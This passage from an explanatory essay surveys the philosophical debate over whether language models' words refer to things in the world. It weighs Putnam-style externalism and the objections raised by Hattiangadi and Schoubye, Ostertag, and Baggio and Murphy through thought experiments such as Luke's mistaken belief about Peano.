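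His reason was that our talk about apples is connected with apples in two ways. *Language entry rules* take us from seeing an apple to saying "I see an apple". *Language exit rules* take us from saying "I am going to buy some apples" to buying them. A machine that only turns sentences into other sentences has neither kind of rule. Two such machines could go on exchanging sentences about apples even if nothing else existed.

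The machine's designers have handled apples, so there is a causal chain from apples to its sentences. Putnam thought this chain was too weak, mainly because the machine would go on talking in the same way if all the apples disappeared. That is a poor reason by itself, because people can do the same. If a disease killed the last elm yesterday, a city dweller who hasn't heard the news will use the word "elm" today exactly as before, and it will still refer to elms. Putnam could answer that the city dweller can recognize trees, even if not elms, and that the foresters' news will eventually reach him. The second point depends on the city dweller's place in a community, and a machine might have such a place too.

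Many current systems also accept images and operate other software, so Putnam's verdict does not apply to them directly. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that senses and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A model that takes in images, for example, might learn only patterns among pixels. On their view, reference depends on whether learning has selected the system's internal states because they carry information that guides successful behavior.

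### Borrowing the community's words

A *language model* is a program that learns to predict how a text continues from a very large collection of texts. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, used Putnam's account of elms to argue that learning only from text need not prevent reference. They describe Luke, a logic student who has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim to a friend, he says something false about Peano, although his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel. Luke's word refers to Peano because he got it from people whose use of it goes back to Peano.

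A language model might learn from the same sentence and produce the same claim. Skeptics say the model has been trained only on strings of symbols, which alone do not determine what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that these strings have a history of use, which can determine the reference whether or not the model has information about it. The question is then whether the model belongs to the community that uses the word. They do not claim to have settled this, but they think a system that converses in ordinary ways looks more like Luke than like an ant.

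Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" They expect most people to say that he has joined our community and can refer to Peano. Izzy lacks nearly all of Putnam's entry and exit rules, so the case is good evidence that reference does not require them for most words. It is weaker evidence about language models, since Izzy wants to get out, and readers may count him as a speaker because they assume he means something by his messages.

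### Is a causal link enough?

Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), give the least demanding answer. They think philosophers built externalism around human beings and need to remove the features that only humans have. Their example is SmartCredit, an imaginary program that rates people's credit. It has no intention of preserving the reference of anyone's words, so on Kripke's account it would be hard to say that it refers to anything. They propose that its training can connect its outputs with the world, as a naming ceremony does for a person's name. A name then stands for the main causal source of the information the system associates with it, even if much of that information is false.

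Luke may be a problem for this proposal, since he associates "Peano" only with a garbled fact about Gödel. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) raise another problem in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Millions of people are named "Muhammad". If the main source of a model's information under that name is a famous boxer, the name will refer to the boxer even when the model tells some other Muhammad his credit score. Cappelen and Dever could reply that the main source should be the information used in that conversation. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also point out that causal relations are everywhere and that most effects do not represent their causes.

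Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's history cannot determine its reference by itself. History can explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, since our word's history involved no XYZ, but it cannot explain why the word doesn't refer to oxygen, which was present whenever H₂O was. Adding that we defer to chemists does not help, because they too use "water" in the presence of oxygen, and what they count as water varies with the experiment.

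This is a version of the qua problem, and it shows that the people who introduced "water" must have done more than come into contact with water. But a newcomer who borrows the word does not have to solve the problem again, because by the time Luke or a language model encounters "water", the community already uses it for the liquid and not for one of its elements. Ostertag's objection therefore refutes the claim that history alone creates reference, but not the claim that a newcomer can inherit it.

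### Must a speaker intend to follow the community?

Ostertag's other objection applies to those who start using a name that already exists, because it relies on Kripke's requirement that a new user of a name intend to keep its reference. Ostertag concludes that a language model can refer if it has such intentions or if Kripke was wrong to require them, and he doubts that either is true.

Mandelkern and Linzen distinguished stronger and weaker versions of the requirement. Speakers do not have to intend to refer to whatever fits their beliefs, because Luke would then refer to Gödel. Nor do they have to think explicitly about their community, because young children refer without doing so. A more plausible requirement is an implicit intention to use the word as the community does. Mandelkern and Linzen left open whether language models can have such an intention, and warned against demanding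 more of models than of children.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that models have no such intentions. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is really a piece of sports equipment, and everyone else takes her to be talking about that. They think most people would still say she said something false, so her intention must have determined which meaning "bat" had. On the rival view, which they call *weak deference*, a word has its usual meaning if the user got it by interacting with a community that uses it that way. They reject this view because it leaves out what the user intends.

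They argue that a model has nothing that could play the role of Sita's intention, since it converts text into numerical codes and the code for "bat" is the same for the animal and the equipment. But the code is the same only at the first stage of processing. Later stages compute a new representation for each occurrence of the word, which depends on the surrounding text and often distinguishes the two senses. Their definition of an implicit intention is also modest, since it requires only that an internal representation with the right content explain what the speaker says. Whether a model's representations have such content is partly an empirical question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports Ellie Pavlick's similar argument that researchers should settle the matter by studying the representations themselves and not by thought experiment alone.

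Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that a model's representations might distinguish the two senses of "bat" without being connected to bats of either kind. They imagine a community whose language, English\*, has the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model that learned from them would end up in exactly the same state as one that learned from ours. They conclude that models are not sensitive to meaning. But the two models are duplicates in different communities, like Putnam and his double who calls beeches "elms". An externalist expects such duplicates' words to differ in reference, so the example does not show that either model's words refer to nothing.

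If Cappelen and Deutsch are right about the anarchist Alfred, even human speakers can do without the intention Kripke requires, as long as they are not giving the word a new use. But joining a practice must take more than not giving the word a new use, because an ant whose track happens to spell "Peano" meets that condition too. The user must at least have acquired the word from earlier users. A parrot can do that, so Putnam's requirement that speakers know a word's stereotype is also relevant. Mandelkern and Linzen think language models can meet the part of this requirement that concerns inferences between sentences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree".

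### People refer, but words do not

Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object to the externalist premise. Like Chomsky, they hold that referring is something people do with words. To refer, a speaker needs communicative intentions and mental structures that connect language with the world, and they think models have neither. They add that causal histories explain reference much better for names and words like "water" than for "democracy", and that it is unclear what "here" could refer to when a model produces it.

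They also ask us to imagine a model that has learned only from photographs of ant tracks that happened to spell English sentences. They think its fluency would obviously have no philosophical significance. Mandelkern and Linzen can agree, because those tracks have no history of use. On their view, the model would differ from one that learned the same sentences from people, even if the two were internally identical.

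Baggio and Murphy still want to call a model's statements true or false. If a model writes that Peano taught in Bologna, they do not want the sentence's truth to depend on how each reader interprets it. They suggest that the text can be *about* Peano even though neither the model nor its words refer to him. This solves the practical problem, but it gives the model's text much of what externalists wanted from reference.

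Others compare a model's output to a copy. A photocopy of a book is meaningful although the photocopier has no intentions. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend a related view, on which a model's words can refer even if the model does not belong to our community, because its outputs depend on which texts people can understand. They also discuss a difficulty for the comparison, which is that a model may invent a new name for something, and then there is no earlier use for it to copy. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a photocopy is meaningful only because copying preserves the meaning of the original. In their view, a model's outputs depend only on features that have nothing to do with meaning, such as statistical patterns, and not on whether anyone can understand the texts it learned from. They think that readers attribute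 a pretended, or "ersatz", meaning to its output.

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) warns that appealing to history alone makes reference look too simple, like a line running from a model's output back through its training texts to an object. In Putnam's own account, speakers also rely on one another to settle doubtful cases.

Language models may also affect what words mean without referring to anything themselves. *Technohybridism* (2026) starts from Putnam's and Burge's view that a community's practices help determine what its words mean, and examines how those practices change when people start using model-generated text. Evans's example of "Madagascar" suggests that if a program repeated the same mistaken use of a word to enough people for long enough, the mistake could become the word's new use.
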